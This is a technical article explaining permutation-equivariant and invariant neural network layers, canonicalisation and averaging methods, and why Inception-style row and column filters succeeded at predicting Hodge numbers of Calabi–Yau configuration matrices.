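Take n items with one number each, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and a linear layer y = Θx, where Θ is an n×n matrix of weights. Equivariance requires Θ(Px) = P(Θx) for every permutation matrix P, which is the same as

PᵀΘP = Θ.

The left side is Θ with its rows and columns reordered in the same way. The weight from item j to item i must therefore equal the weight between any two items to which a reordering can carry j and i. Some reordering carries any item to any other, so all the diagonal weights are equal. Some reordering also carries any pair of different items to any other such pair, so all the off-diagonal weights are equal. Only two free numbers are left:

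Θ = λI + γ11ᵀ, or yᵢ = λxᵢ + γ(x₁ + … + xₙ).

Here I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017) proved in *Deep Sets* that this form is necessary and sufficient, including when the layer then applies a function such as the sigmoid to every output. Any constant the layer adds must be the same for every item.

With four items, λ = 2 and γ = 1, the matrix has 3 on its diagonal and 1 everywhere else. The input (3, 1, 0, 2) sums to 6, so the output is (12, 8, 6, 10).

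Each row of this matrix is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, so the layer is a circular convolution with a filter as wide as the axis. Any linear layer that is equivariant to all permutations must be a circular convolution, because cyclic shifts are permutations and only circular convolutions are equivariant to every shift. The other permutations also require all the off-centre weights to be equal. A filter narrower than the axis has a weight of zero for at least one offset, so all its off-centre weights must be zero. The only narrow filter that is equivariant to every permutation therefore has width one, and it multiplies every item by the same number.

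The table compares a filter of width three (weights 1, 3, 1) with the full-width filter above. Both filters wrap around at the ends. The second input is the first with its two middle items swapped.

| Input | Width three | Full width |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0, 2 | 12, 6, 3, 9 | 12, 8, 6, 10 |
| 3, 0, 1, 2 | 11, 4, 5, 10 | 12, 6, 8, 10 |

The full-width filter swaps the two middle outputs and leaves the others unchanged. With the narrow filter, the first item's output drops from 12 to 11, even though the set is the same and the first item has not moved.

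Each item usually has several numbers, so λ and γ become matrices that mix the channels. For 100 points with three coordinates and 64 output channels, the layer has 2 · 3 · 64 = 384 weights and 64 constants, while a fully connected layer would have 1,920,000 weights. The Rényi Institute's lecture notes, *Permutation Invariant and Equivariant Linear Layers*, replace the sum with the mean and point out that the same weights then work for sets of any size. Zaheer and colleagues also tried the maximum, which did better in some applications.

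### What a sum over items can represent

A network that gives one answer for the whole set needs an invariant function. Zaheer and colleagues use

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)),

where the sum runs over the items x in X, and φ and ρ are ordinary networks. The first turns each item into a list of numbers, and the second computes the answer from the sum of these lists.

This can express more than it might seem to. Pnevmatikakis (2019), in *Invariant and Equivariant Neural Networks*, gives the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂(x₁ + x₂ + 3), which multiplies the two items together. Let φ(x) = (x, x², x³) and call the three sums u, v and w. Then

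f = uv − w + 3(u² − v)/2.

For the items 1 and 2, the sums are 3, 5 and 9, and the formula gives 15 − 9 + 6 = 12, which equals 1 · 2 · 6.

Zaheer and colleagues proved that every invariant function has this form if the items come from a countable collection, such as the words of a dictionary. For real numbers, they proved it only for sets of a fixed size. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) gives the version that matters in practice, that networks of this type can approximate any continuous invariant function on sets of a fixed size. According to *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020), later work extended the result to equivariant functions built by stacking the layers λI + γ11ᵀ.

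These theorems are about whether suitable functions φ and ρ exist. The version that Pnevmatikakis presents lets φ produce up to n + 1 numbers for a set of n elements, so a network that compresses a large set into a short list may lose information the task needs.

Zaheer and colleagues tested whether the symmetry helps with sets larger than any in training. They trained networks to sum at most 10 digits, given as text or as handwritten images, then tested them on sums of up to 100 digits in text or 50 in images. The set network stayed much more accurate than two recurrent networks, which read the digits one at a time. On images its accuracy fell with length, at about the rate expected if it misread 1% of digits, which would make about 40% of 50-digit sums wrong (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). On ModelNet40, the collection of three-dimensional objects that Jaegle and colleagues also used, a set network classified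 90% of the objects correctly from 5,000 points each and 82% from 100.

A set network cannot represent a function that depends on the order of the items, so it suits the columns of a medical table only if each value is paired with the name of its column. Each row is then a set of pairs such as (age, 52).

### Matrices whose rows and columns move separately

In a matrix of ratings, the users and the films can change order independently. A linear layer from one such matrix to another has a weight for each pair of an output entry and an input entry. Reorderings preserve only two facts about such a pair, namely whether the entries share a row and whether they share a column. That makes four cases, so the layer has four weights. Hartford, Graham and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Models of Interactions Across Sets*, proved that no layer with this symmetry can be more general. With averages instead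 of sums, the output for user n and film m is

Yₙₘ = w₁ · (the rating itself) + w₂ · (the film's average) + w₃ · (the user's average) + w₄ · (the average of all ratings) + w₅,

usually followed by a nonlinear function. With several channels there are four weights for every pair of an input and an output channel, and one constant for each output channel.

Even one such layer can give a sensible estimate of a missing rating. Suppose w₂ = w₃ = 1, w₄ = −1 and the other two parameters are zero. If the film's average rating is 4.2, the user's is 3.0 and the overall average is 3.5, the layer outputs 4.2 + 3.0 − 3.5 = 3.7.

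Most entries of a ratings matrix are missing, so Hartford and colleagues average only over the observed ones. Since no weight belongs to a particular user or film, the trained network also works for users and films that were not in its training data. They even trained it on film ratings and tested it on music ratings, with surprisingly good results. But the network takes the whole matrix as one input. Large matrices do not fit in a graphics processor's memory, and predictions from a sample of the entries are typically worse.

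This layer is again a circular convolution, with a filter the size of the whole matrix. The filter has one value at its centre, another along the rest of the centre row, a third along the rest of the centre column and a fourth everywhere else. A 3×3 filter on a larger matrix respects row and column permutations only if all its weights except the centre one are zero.

### Matrices whose rows and columns move together

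Renumbering the nodes of a graph reorders the rows and columns of its adjacency matrix in the same way. These reorderings form a smaller group than independent reorderings of rows and columns, so respecting them restricts the weights less. In *Invariant and Equivariant Graph Networks*, Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2018) worked out how many weights remain free.

A weight connects the input entry (k, l) to the output entry (i, j), so it has four indices. Renumbering can change all four, but equal indices stay equal and different ones stay different. Two weights must therefore be the same whenever their indices have the same pattern of equalities. There are 15 patterns, one for each way to divide the four indices into groups. All four can be equal (1 way), exactly three equal (4), two separate pairs equal (3), only one pair equal (6) or all different (1).

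Maron and colleagues list 15 simple operations that can be combined to produce every layer of this kind. Each operation takes one of six quantities and copies it to particular places in the output.

| Quantity | Where the layer puts it | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| An entry of the matrix | the same place, or mirrored across the diagonal | 2 |
| A diagonal entry | its own place, its whole row, or its whole column | 3 |
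| The sum of a row | that row, the matching column, or the matching diagonal entry | 3 |
| The sum of a column | that column, the matching row, or the matching diagonal entry | 3 |
| The sum of the diagonal | every entry, or the diagonal only | 2 |
| The sum of the whole matrix | every entry, or the diagonal only | 2 |

The layer can also add two constants, one to the diagonal entries and one to the others. If links have no direction and no node links to itself, many of these operations give the same result, and the first layer has only 6 distinct ones. The number of operations does not depend on the number of nodes, so one network can process graphs of different sizes. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Dynamic Graph Representation Learning* (2025), for example, still uses the same 15 operations for graphs that change over time.

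Most of the 15 linear maps are not convolutions. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so it cannot treat the diagonal differently from other entries. With four or more nodes, the only circular convolutions equivariant to renumbering are the four-weight layers for ratings matrices.

The four-weight layer assumes too much symmetry for graphs. A graph of two nodes that each link to themselves has adjacency rows 10 and 01, while a graph of two nodes that link to each other has rows 01 and 10. Swapping the rows turns one matrix into the other, so an invariant network made of four-weight layers must give the same output for both graphs.

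Maron and colleagues measured this on 40×40 matrices of random numbers between 0 and 10. When the task was to sum the diagonal, the network with 15 weights had a squared error of at most 0.005. The network with four weights had an error above 300, hardly better than the 333 from always guessing the mean. When the task was to average each matrix with its mirror image, the 15-weight network had an error below 0.0001 and the four-weight network had an error of 2.09. A predictor that uses the correct value of each entry and guesses the mean for the mirrored one would have almost exactly the same error as the four-weight network. Extra layers did not help with either task.

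The 15-weight layers have limits too, because no choice of weights lets a network built from them distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles. In both graphs every node has two links, so all the row and column sums are the same. After one layer, an output entry can depend only on whether it lies on the diagonal, belongs to a linked pair or belongs to an unlinked pair, and the three possible values are the same in both graphs. The same argument applies to every later layer.

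The survey *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the limit in general terms. Networks of this type can tell apart the same graphs as the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a classical procedure that repeatedly relabels the parts of a graph according to the labels around them. Using arrays with more axes, which hold a value for every group of three or more nodes, lets both the networks and the test tell more graphs apart. With three axes, a layer has 203 weights per pair of channels, and the array for 100 nodes has a million entries.

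Many graph networks use *message passing*, in which every node repeatedly collects information from the nodes it links to. Renumbering the nodes has no effect because the links determine each node's neighbours. Maron and colleagues proved that their network can approximate any message-passing network as closely as desired. In tests, their network did about as well as the best methods on three collections of social-network graphs and slightly worse on five from biology.

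### Attention without position labels

A transformer's self-attention layer has the same symmetry as the set layer. Let X be a matrix with one row per item. The layer computes three matrices from it, Q = XA, K = XB and V = XC, where A, B and C are learned, and outputs

Y = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

Row i of QKᵀ contains item i's scores for all the items. The number of columns in Q and K is d. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each output is a weighted average of the rows of V.

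Reordering the items changes X to PX. The scores QKᵀ become PQKᵀPᵀ, with rows and columns reordered together. Softmax works on each row separately, so the weights are reordered in the same way. V becomes PV, and since PᵀP = I, the output becomes PY. For example, with one number per item and A = B = C = 1, the items (0, 1) give the outputs (0.5, 0.73), and (1, 0) gives (0.73, 0.5).

If all the scores are equal, every output is the mean of the rows of V, which is the γ term of the set layer. The shortcut connection that transformers add around each attention layer supplies the λ term. Attention generalises the set layer by letting the weights depend on the items' contents. It also takes more computation, since 2,000 points require four million scores, whereas a set layer needs one sum. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) uses both designs because the order of independent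 observations should not affect what a model infers from them.

Position labels break permutation symmetry, as does the mask in language models that lets each word draw only on earlier words. A network for sets omits both. When columns have a fixed but arbitrary order, a learned label for each column identifies it without any assumptions about its neighbours. The transformers of Jaegle and colleagues handled shuffled pixels this way.

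### Training on many orders, or averaging over them

*Augmentation* means training an ordinary network on reordered copies of the examples. It works well for small groups of transformations. In *Group invariant machine learning by fundamental domain projections*, Aslan, Platt and Sheard (2022) trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits turned by multiples of 90 degrees. Adding all four rotations of each training digit raised its accuracy from 94.1% to 96.1%. With permutations, training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and the network isn't guaranteed to give the same answer for the rest.

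Averaging does give a guarantee. If f is any network, then

F(x) = (1/n!) Σ f(Px),

where the sum runs over all n! orders, is exactly invariant. For 10 items this means running the network 3,628,800 times per prediction, and for 20 items about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ times. In practice one can only average over a random sample, which makes the result approximately invariant at best.

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, compared these methods with ones that need less computation. They turned each MNIST digit into a set of 100 points on a plane, stored in random order, and trained the same fully connected network in five ways. In all but the first two rows, the network received one random draw from the permitted orders in each training step, and its predictions were averaged over 1 to 25 draws.

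| Method | 1 draw | 5 draws | 10 draws | 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points as stored | 25.5% | – | – | – |
| Points sorted from left to right | 85.6% | – | – | – |
| Any order | 21.0% | 22.4% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Sorted along fixed directions, weighted | 75.5% | 85.6% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Sorted along random directions | 74.2% | 85.9% | 87.6% | 88.7% |

Drawing from all possible orders was no better than doing nothing. Each digit appeared in 60 of about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders during training. Sorting the points from left to right more than tripled the accuracy.

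The methods in the last two rows average over a few chosen orders, which is called *frame averaging*. The set of orders depends on the input, so that reordering the input leaves the resulting lists unchanged. The method in the fourth row sorts the points along a number of fixed directions in the plane. It weights each order by the smallest gap between any two points along that direction, so an order counts for little if two points have nearly the same position along it. For n distinct points with d coordinates, (n − 1)d directions are enough to ensure that at least one separates all the points, which gives 198 orders for these digits.

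### One standard order

*Canonicalisation* uses a fixed rule to reorder every input into a single standard form, which is then passed to an ordinary network. The result is invariant because all the orders of an input have the same standard form. If the task needs one output per item, the program undoes the reordering afterwards.

Aslan and colleagues demonstrated this on *Cayley tables*, the multiplication tables of groups. The entry in row i and column j is the product of elements i and j, and each element appears once in every row and column. They divided the five different groups with 12 elements into two classes, then shuffled the rows and columns of their tables independently until each class had 20,000 examples. A network then had to classify each shuffled table. There are (12!)², or about 2 × 10¹⁷, possible shuffles.

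A fully connected network had an accuracy of 0.501, the same as guessing. Aslan and colleagues then sorted the columns by their entries in the first row and the rows by their entries in the first column, both in ascending order. A linear classifier trained on the sorted inputs reached 0.994.

A group with three elements shows what the sorting does. Its table has the rows 123, 231 and 312, and one way of shuffling it gives 132, 321 and 213. Sorting the columns by the first row gives 123, 312 and 231. Sorting the rows by the first column gives 123, 231 and 312, which is the original table. This happens for every shuffle of every Cayley table. If the task was as described, sorting reduces 40,000 examples to five different tables, and the classifier only had to memorise five answers. (It should then have made no mistakes at all, so some detail of the set-up must be missing.)

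The result shows that a correct standard form can help a great deal, but this task was unusually easy to put into one because the shuffling moved the rows and columns without changing the entries. Renumbering the group's elements as well would change the entries, and sorting would no longer produce a single table. For the cyclic group with 12 elements, sorting would leave 9,979,200 possible tables.

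The task comes from a harder version in *Learning Algebraic Structures* (He and Kim, 2019), which trained classifiers to tell whether two shuffled tables came from the same group. The training pairs came from three of the groups and the test pairs from the other two. Accuracy was 49%, again no better than guessing.

In the same paper, ordinary classifiers seemed to do well on other shuffled tables. In one task, they recognised *simple* groups, which cannot be broken down into smaller ones, with 98% accuracy among the 602 groups with up to 70 elements. This is weak evidence that they had learned to ignore the order, for two reasons. First, He and Kim padded every table with zeros to 70×70, so a group's size was plainly visible, and size nearly determines whether a group is simple. Up to 70 elements, the only simple groups are those with a prime number of elements and one with 60. Second, the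 classifiers had trained on other shuffles of the same groups.

*Learning the Graphical Nature of Symmetries* (2026) takes up such questions but represents each group as a graph. It compares a fully connected network on the raw list of links with two message-passing networks, which respect renumbering by design.

### Ties

Sorting works on Cayley tables because no row or column contains the same entry twice. Suppose instead that a matrix has the rows 001 and 100. Its first row and first column are in ascending order, so the rule leaves it unchanged. Swapping the first two columns gives the rows 001 and 010, which the rule also leaves unchanged. The matrix therefore has two standard forms, because sorting the first row can't determine the order of the two columns that start with zero.

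Sparse matrices of small integers have many such ties. Aslan and colleagues suggest that this is why sorting did poorly on shuffled matrices that describe Calabi–Yau manifolds, which are shapes studied in string theory. They instead choose the order that minimises the sum of products between the matrix's entries and the corresponding entries of a fixed reference matrix. Ties are then rare, but finding the best order exactly would mean trying every order, so they search step by step.

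Comparing further rows or columns resolves some ties, but for graphs there is no easy way to resolve them all. A rule that gives every graph exactly one standard form can also be used to tell whether two differently numbered graphs are the same, so finding that form is at least as hard as making that comparison.

### Why the standard order has to jump

Sorting also causes trouble when values are nearly tied. For example, sorting the points (0, 1) and (0.01, 5) by their first coordinate gives the network the list 0, 1, 0.01, 5. If the first point moves to (0.02, 1), the order swaps and the list becomes 0.01, 5, 0.02, 1. A tiny change in the points has caused a large change in the list, so the network's prediction can jump.

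Sorting plain numbers avoids this problem because two numbers are equal at the moment they change places, so the sorted list changes without jumping. Dym and colleagues proved that no ordering rule avoids jumps for points with two or more coordinates.

No rule can order every pair of distinct points on a plane without jumps. If one could, we could turn a pair slowly by 180 degrees about its midpoint. The points never meet, so the first entry in the list would have to follow the same point throughout and end where the other point began. But the set is then the same as at the start, so the rule would also have to give the original list, with its first entry in the original place, which is a contradiction.

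Dym and colleagues proved that averaging over orders with equal weights prevents jumps in the output for every continuous network only if the average includes all n! orders. Unequal weights can avoid jumps with fewer orders, because an order's weight can fall to zero before two points change places. In their experiment, weighted averaging removed about a fifth of the errors that remained after sorting, but each prediction took 25 runs of the network instead of one.

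### Which standard order is best?

Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, studied how much the jumps matter for learning. They use a bound on the gap between training and test error that grows with the *covering number*, which is the number of small balls of a given radius needed to cover all the inputs the network may receive. This number is largest if inputs arrive in any order and smallest if the network treats all orders of a set as one input. With canonicalisation it falls in between, depending on the rule. Sorting plain numbers gives as good a bound as building in the symmetry, but a rule that jumps at many inputs can give a bound as bad as having no rule.

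Two rules for sorting points with several coordinates have been compared. *Lexicographic* sorting orders points by the first coordinate and breaks ties with the next ones. The other rule lists points in the order they are reached by a *Hilbert curve*, a path that passes through every cell of a fine grid and always moves to an adjacent cell. The covering number grows exponentially with the number of points under lexicographic sorting, but only polynomially with the Hilbert curve. For 100 points in a unit square and a radius of 0.1, the formulas give more than 10⁷⁰ for lexicographic sorting and at most about 10²⁵ for a network with the symmetry built in.

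The bounds are too large to be useful on their own, since no training set has anywhere near 10²⁵ examples. They can only be used to rank the methods, and even the ranking is uncertain because the bounds may not be tight. The ranking did hold in an experiment on ModelNet, with the same fully connected network in the first three rows.

| Method | Accuracy, 10 categories | Accuracy, 40 categories | Gap between training and test, 40 categories |
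|---|---|---|---|
| Points unsorted | 57.3% | 44.1% | 55.9 points |
| Lexicographic order | 76.2% | 69.2% | 25.6 points |
| Hilbert order | 78.2% | 74.2% | 8.2 points |
| Deep Sets | 81.3% | 75.5% | 3.9 points |

The unsorted network classified every training object correctly but misclassified more than half of the new ones. All four models are simple, and Zaheer and colleagues' own set network scored much higher on the 40 categories.

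Averaging also beat canonicalisation where the group was small enough to average over completely. On MNIST digits rotated by random angles, a convolutional network scored 94.7%. Adding a learned rule that first rotates each digit by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees to a standard orientation raised this to 96.5%, and averaging over all four rotations instead raised it to 97.3%. Chemists have seen something similar with SMILES strings, which represent a molecule as a line of text that depends on the starting atom. Sverdlov and colleagues cite reports that training on randomly chosen strings often works better than always using the standard one.

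However, as Sverdlov and colleagues acknowledge, Tahmasebi and Jegelka proved in 2025 that in some settings a canonicalised model can represent the target more accurately than an averaged one and have a lower error once there is enough data. Canonicalisation also needs by far the least computation for large groups, since the network runs once per prediction. The method can also be applied to the weights of a neural network, whose hidden units have no natural order. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) sorts the units of each layer by the constant each one adds, and excludes certain exceptional networks from its guarantee.

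The rule used to put an exchangeable axis into a standard order also determines which items a convolutional network treats as neighbours. Lexicographic sorting can put two points from opposite edges of an object side by side because their first coordinates are similar. Points that are close together along a Hilbert curve are also close together in space, so locality holds at least approximately. However, two points that are close in space can lie on distant parts of the curve, and a narrow filter would then never combine them directly.

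## Why did a convolutional network work on Calabi–Yau matrices?

Convolutional networks have done very well on one collection of matrices whose rows and columns are both exchangeable. The matrices come from string theory, which needs six more dimensions than the three we see. Physicists suppose the extra six are curled up into a shape too small to notice, and Calabi–Yau manifolds are leading candidates for that shape. The shape's topology determines, among other things, how many generations of particles exist.

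The simplest Calabi–Yau manifolds are *complete intersections*, the sets of points where several polynomial equations hold at once. The equations use coordinates from one or more projective spaces. A projective space of dimension n has n + 1 coordinates, of which only the ratios matter. A *configuration matrix* has a row for each projective space and a column for each equation, and each entry is the degree of the column's equation in the coordinates of the row's space.

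In the matrix with rows 110 and 213, for example, each row must add up to n + 1, so the two spaces have dimensions 1 and 5. The three equations reduce the total from six dimensions to three, as the construction requires. These are complex dimensions, each equal to two ordinary ones, so the manifold has six ordinary dimensions.

Exchanging two rows only changes the order of the projective spaces, and exchanging two columns only changes the order of the equations. The manifold stays the same, so any property f of it must satisfy f(PAQ) = f(A) for all permutation matrices P and Q. The rows and columns can be reordered independently, as in a ratings matrix.

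A catalogue from the 1980s contains 7,890 of these matrices, from 1×1 to 12×15, with entries from 0 to 5. Most entries are 0, and most of the rest are 1. Programs pad the smaller matrices with zeros to 12×15. The rows and columns of each matrix can then be ordered in 12! × 15!, or about 6 × 10²⁰, ways.

The usual task is to predict the *Hodge number* h¹¹, a whole number from 0 to 19 that counts the independent ways of changing the manifold's size. Calculating it exactly requires lengthy algebra. *Deep-Learning the Landscape* (2017) drew the matrices as small pictures, with a colour for each value from 0 to 5, and tested whether a network could learn Hodge numbers from them.

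A simple rule, that h¹¹ equals the number of rows, holds for 4,874 of the catalogue's matrices, or 61.8%. Geometers call such matrices *favourable*. Counts in *Getting CICY High* (Bull, He and colleagues, 2019) show that the rule holds for all 621 manifolds with h¹¹ from 1 to 4. It holds for none with h¹¹ above 12, since no matrix has more than 12 rows. A network therefore has to predict h¹¹ correctly for more than 61.8% of the matrices to improve on the rule.

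### Three networks compared

Bull and colleagues remark that convolutional networks are best suited to inputs with translation or rotation symmetry, which configuration matrices lack. A year later, Erbin and Finotello (2020), in *Inception Neural Network for Complete Intersection Calabi-Yau 3-folds*, reported these accuracies for h¹¹:

| Share of the catalogue used for training | Fully connected | Standard convolutional | Inception |
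|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 77% | 92.5% | 98.7% |
| 50% | about 74% | 84.9% | 98.3% |
| 30% | about 68% | 78.5% | 97.6% |

The last column shows their own network, modelled on Google's Inception, an image classifier that applies filters of several sizes side by side. With 30% of the data, their network makes about a ninth as many errors as the standard convolutional network.

The comparison with the fully connected network is loose. Another team designed and tuned that network, and Erbin and Finotello read its accuracies off a graph in *Machine Learning CICY Threefolds* (2018). It had about 1.58 million weights, compared with 580,000 for the standard convolutional network and 234,000 for Inception. For Inception, Erbin and Finotello also left 39 unusual matrices out of the training data and averaged the predictions of five trained networks.

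In the 2018 paper, a fully connected network with a single hidden layer recognised favourable matrices, those to which the row-counting rule applies, with 90.5% accuracy.

### Filters as long as the matrix

The Inception network applies two kinds of filter in parallel. A 1×15 filter spans a whole row, which is one projective space, and a 12×1 filter spans a whole column, which is one equation. The network stacks the outputs of both as channels. It does this three times, with 32, 64 and 32 filters of each kind, and has no pooling layers. The last layer predicts h¹¹ as a weighted sum of the resulting 12 × 15 × 64 = 11,520 numbers, with a separate weight for each.

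Reordering the rows of a matrix only reorders the outputs of a row filter, and the same holds for columns and a column filter. The table shows this for the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 3), using a row filter with weights 1, 2, 4 and a column filter with weights 1, 2.

| Matrix | Row filter | Column filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 16 | 5, 3, 6 |
| Rows swapped | 16, 3 | 4, 3, 3 |
| Last two columns swapped | 5, 12 | 5, 6, 3 |

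Swapping two rows swaps the row filter's outputs for those rows, because the filter applies the same weights to each row separately. Swapping two columns changes the output values, because each column has its own weight. The reverse is true of the column filter. Every step uses both kinds of filter, so the network as a whole is not equivariant to reordering either rows or columns, and its last layer ties weights to positions anyway.

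The filters also slide across the matrix, which the network pads with zeros to keep the output at 12×15. The row filter covers all 15 entries of a row only when it computes the eighth column of the output. For the other columns, it covers between 8 and 14. Sliding the filters assumes translation symmetry, which has no basis in the geometry.

Although the network has no permutation symmetry built in, it can easily learn functions that do. Counting the rows is an example. Give a row filter 15 weights of 1, so that its full-width output is the row's sum s. For a real row s is at least 2, since the smallest projective space has two coordinates, and for a blank row it is 0. The quantity

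ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

is then 1 for a real row and 0 for a blank one, and adding it up over the 12 rows gives the number of rows. This takes two filters, and every row of every matrix helps to train them. A fully connected network has to learn to recognise a real row 12 times over, once for each position.

The permutation-equivariant layer that Hartford and colleagues derived for ratings matrices is almost a special case of the same design. If rows and columns wrapped around at their ends, a row filter with one weight at its centre and the same second weight everywhere else would combine each entry with the sum of its row, and a column filter could do the same for its column.

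To test small filters, Erbin and Finotello replaced the two long filters with 3×3 and 5×5 filters, also in parallel, and kept the other settings. The new network had more weights, about 290,000, but did worse than even the standard convolutional network. Its upper layers could still combine distant entries, since three layers of 5×5 filters reach across 13 rows and 13 columns, but having to combine neighbours first hurt its performance on these matrices.

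They conclude that long filters suit the task because the filters apply the same formulas to every equation and every projective space. Erbin, Finotello and colleagues (2021), in *Deep multi-task mining Calabi-Yau four-folds*, add a mathematical reason. The standard calculation of Hodge numbers combines contributions from the projective spaces, and it treats all the spaces as equivalent and all the equations as equivalent. This is a good argument for sharing weights across rows and across columns. It is also an argument for ignoring the order of the entries within a row, but a filter with 15 different weights is sensitive to that order.

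### The order in the catalogue

The order of rows and columns in the stored matrices is less arbitrary than the mathematics allows. Any of the 6 × 10²⁰ arrangements would describe the same manifold, but a catalogue needs only one. Erbin and Finotello (2021) explain in *Machine learning for complete intersection Calabi–Yau manifolds* that authors often choose one by imposing an order on the coefficients, and their paper on the Inception network describes the entries as lexicographically ordered. In effect, the catalogue's compilers put the matrices in a canonical form decades before anyone trained a network on them.

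The rows and columns thus have a consistent order in the data file, although their order makes no difference to the geometry. If a rule puts certain kinds of row near the top, for instance, a row's position is evidence about its contents. Padding also makes position informative when the zeros are all at the bottom and on the right, because an eighth row that isn't blank then means that the matrix has at least eight rows. A network with position-dependent weights can use these clues.

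Erbin and Finotello found signs of this when they added copies of the training matrices with reordered rows and columns. Accuracy seemed to fall, and they suggest that the lexicographic order may be why. The test matrices come from the same catalogue, so the copies train the network on arrangements that do not appear in the test set and make positions less informative.

The review *Machine Learning for Calabi–Yau Geometry and Heterotic Compactification* (Jejjala and Mayorga Peña, 2026) reports the opposite, that adding permuted copies or extra features such as the cubes of the entries improves performance. It cites Bull and colleagues, who used fully connected networks and support vector machines. Both findings may be right, since a weaker model could gain more from additional examples than it loses in positional clues.

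Reordered copies are useful when examples are scarce. *Machine Learning Free Quotients of CICYs* (2025) looks for certain symmetries of the manifolds themselves and has only 568 known positive cases of the simplest type. It generates more positive examples by randomly reordering rows and columns. It later takes a vote among the predictions for several arrangements of the same matrix, which is a form of averaging over a sample of orders.

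### Shuffling the matrices

Aslan and colleagues measured how much the networks' accuracy depended on the stored order. They trained six models on the matrices as stored, and again after giving each matrix its own random reordering of rows and columns. They used half the matrices for training and half for testing. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs.

| Model | Stored order | Shuffled |
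|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 2017 design | 0.554 | 0.395 |
| Fully connected with pre-processing, 2019 design | 0.858 | 0.417 |
| Inception | 0.970 | 0.844 |
| Permutation-invariant network | 0.895 | 0.914 |
| Canonicalisation, then Inception | 0.975 | 0.963 |
| Simple sorting, then Inception | 0.969 | 0.539 |

The paper gives the models' target as the first Hodge number, h¹¹, in the text but as the second, h²¹, in the table's caption. The table's figures fit only h¹¹, because on h²¹, which counts the ways of changing the manifold's shape, Erbin and Finotello's Inception network reached about 50% and their other models at most 36%.

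Shuffling the rows and columns raised the Inception network's error from 3.0% to 15.6%, so the network had been relying on their order. The standard deviation between runs also rose, from 0.009 to 0.117. Putting each shuffled matrix into a standard order brought the error back down to 3.7%. Aslan and colleagues found this order by swapping neighbouring rows or columns from more than 150 starting arrangements. It was not the catalogue's order, so the network needs a consistent order but not that particular one.

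The order still doesn't explain well why the network beat fully connected ones. Inception led them by more than 40 points on shuffled matrices. Both fully connected networks fell to about 40%, well below the 62% that comes from counting rows, a rule that shuffling cannot affect. They had not learned to count rows in arbitrary positions, a failure one would expect of networks that must learn this separately for each position.

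The evidence therefore favours weight sharing along whole rows and columns as the main reason for the success, with the catalogue's order adding roughly the last 13 points. The small filters did badly, which counts against locality. It is still unknown how much of the standard convolutional network's 92.5% came from the order. Aslan and colleagues did not include that network, which uses 5×5 filters, and it could depend on the order much more heavily.

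The permutation-invariant network uses Hartford and colleagues' layers, so shuffling makes no difference to its task and the rise from 0.895 to 0.914 is chance. It beat Inception on shuffled matrices but trailed it by 7.5 points in the stored order, and canonicalisation followed by Inception beat the permutation-invariant network on both. The network has the correct symmetry, but its layers may be too restrictive, with only four weights for each pair of channels, or its training may have been at fault. Aslan and colleagues found that its accuracy varied strongly when they trained on large batches, and they ended up training it on one matrix at a time.

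Simple sorting did badly on the shuffled matrices, probably because of ties. If a matrix has seven real rows and five blank ones, a blank row comes first in 5 out of 12 shuffles, and the columns then keep their random order. Ties did no harm in the stored matrices, presumably because tied rows and columns kept the catalogue's order. It is less clear why sorting the shuffled matrices (0.539) was so much worse than leaving them unsorted (0.844).

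Another way to remove the order is to turn each matrix into a graph. *Detecting Symmetries with Neural Networks* (2020) links entries in the same row with one type of connection and entries in the same column with another. The network receives a list of features of the graph and the eigenvalues of its adjacency matrix, which stay the same when the nodes are renumbered. Erbin and Finotello suggest this representation as a promising way to improve on 50% for h²¹.

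### Larger manifolds and other networks

The catalogue of manifolds with four complex dimensions is far larger, with 921,497 matrices of up to 16×20 entries, and each manifold has four Hodge numbers to predict. For this task, Erbin and colleagues built CICYMiner, a network of about ten million weights that uses the same row and column filters and predicts all four numbers at once. Trained on 30% of the data, it reached an accuracy of 100% for h¹¹, 97% for h²¹, 81% for h³¹ and 49% for h²². An earlier fully connected network had reached 96% for h¹¹ but only 27% for h³¹.

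The next table compares CICYMiner with three alternatives, all trained on 80% of the data. The Inception figures come from a later review, Erbin and Finotello (2023), *Deep learning complete intersection Calabi-Yau manifolds*, and the last row comes from Dao (2024), *Deep Learning Calabi-Yau four folds with hybrid and recurrent neural network architectures*.

| Network | h¹¹ | h²¹ | h³¹ | h²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
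| Inception | 98% | 78% | 72% | 33% |
| CICYMiner | 100% | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| CICYMiner with attention | 100% | 99% | 96% | 81% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 99.9% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 84.8% |

CICYMiner's gain over plain Inception comes largely from its training set-up. Its loss function limits the influence of extreme values, and when Erbin and colleagues replaced it with the usual squared error, accuracy on h²² dropped from 83% to 50%. Adding attention modules between the convolutions did not raise accuracy, but it cut training from 300 passes through the data to about 100.

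Two known equations relate the four Hodge numbers to the Euler number, which is easy to compute from the matrix. We can therefore calculate the other two Hodge numbers from h¹¹ and h²¹, and with this step CICYMiner's accuracy is 100% for all four.

Dao's best single network at this training size is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which reads the matrix one line at a time and contains no convolution. Like the long filters, it applies the same weights to every line, has a separate weight for each position within a line, and ignores which positions are adjacent. Its results fit the view that sharing weights between whole lines is what matters. Dao also tried hybrids that put convolutional layers before a recurrent one. When both were trained on 72% of the data, the best hybrid scored 81.0% on h²², slightly ahead of the best LSTM at 78.6%.

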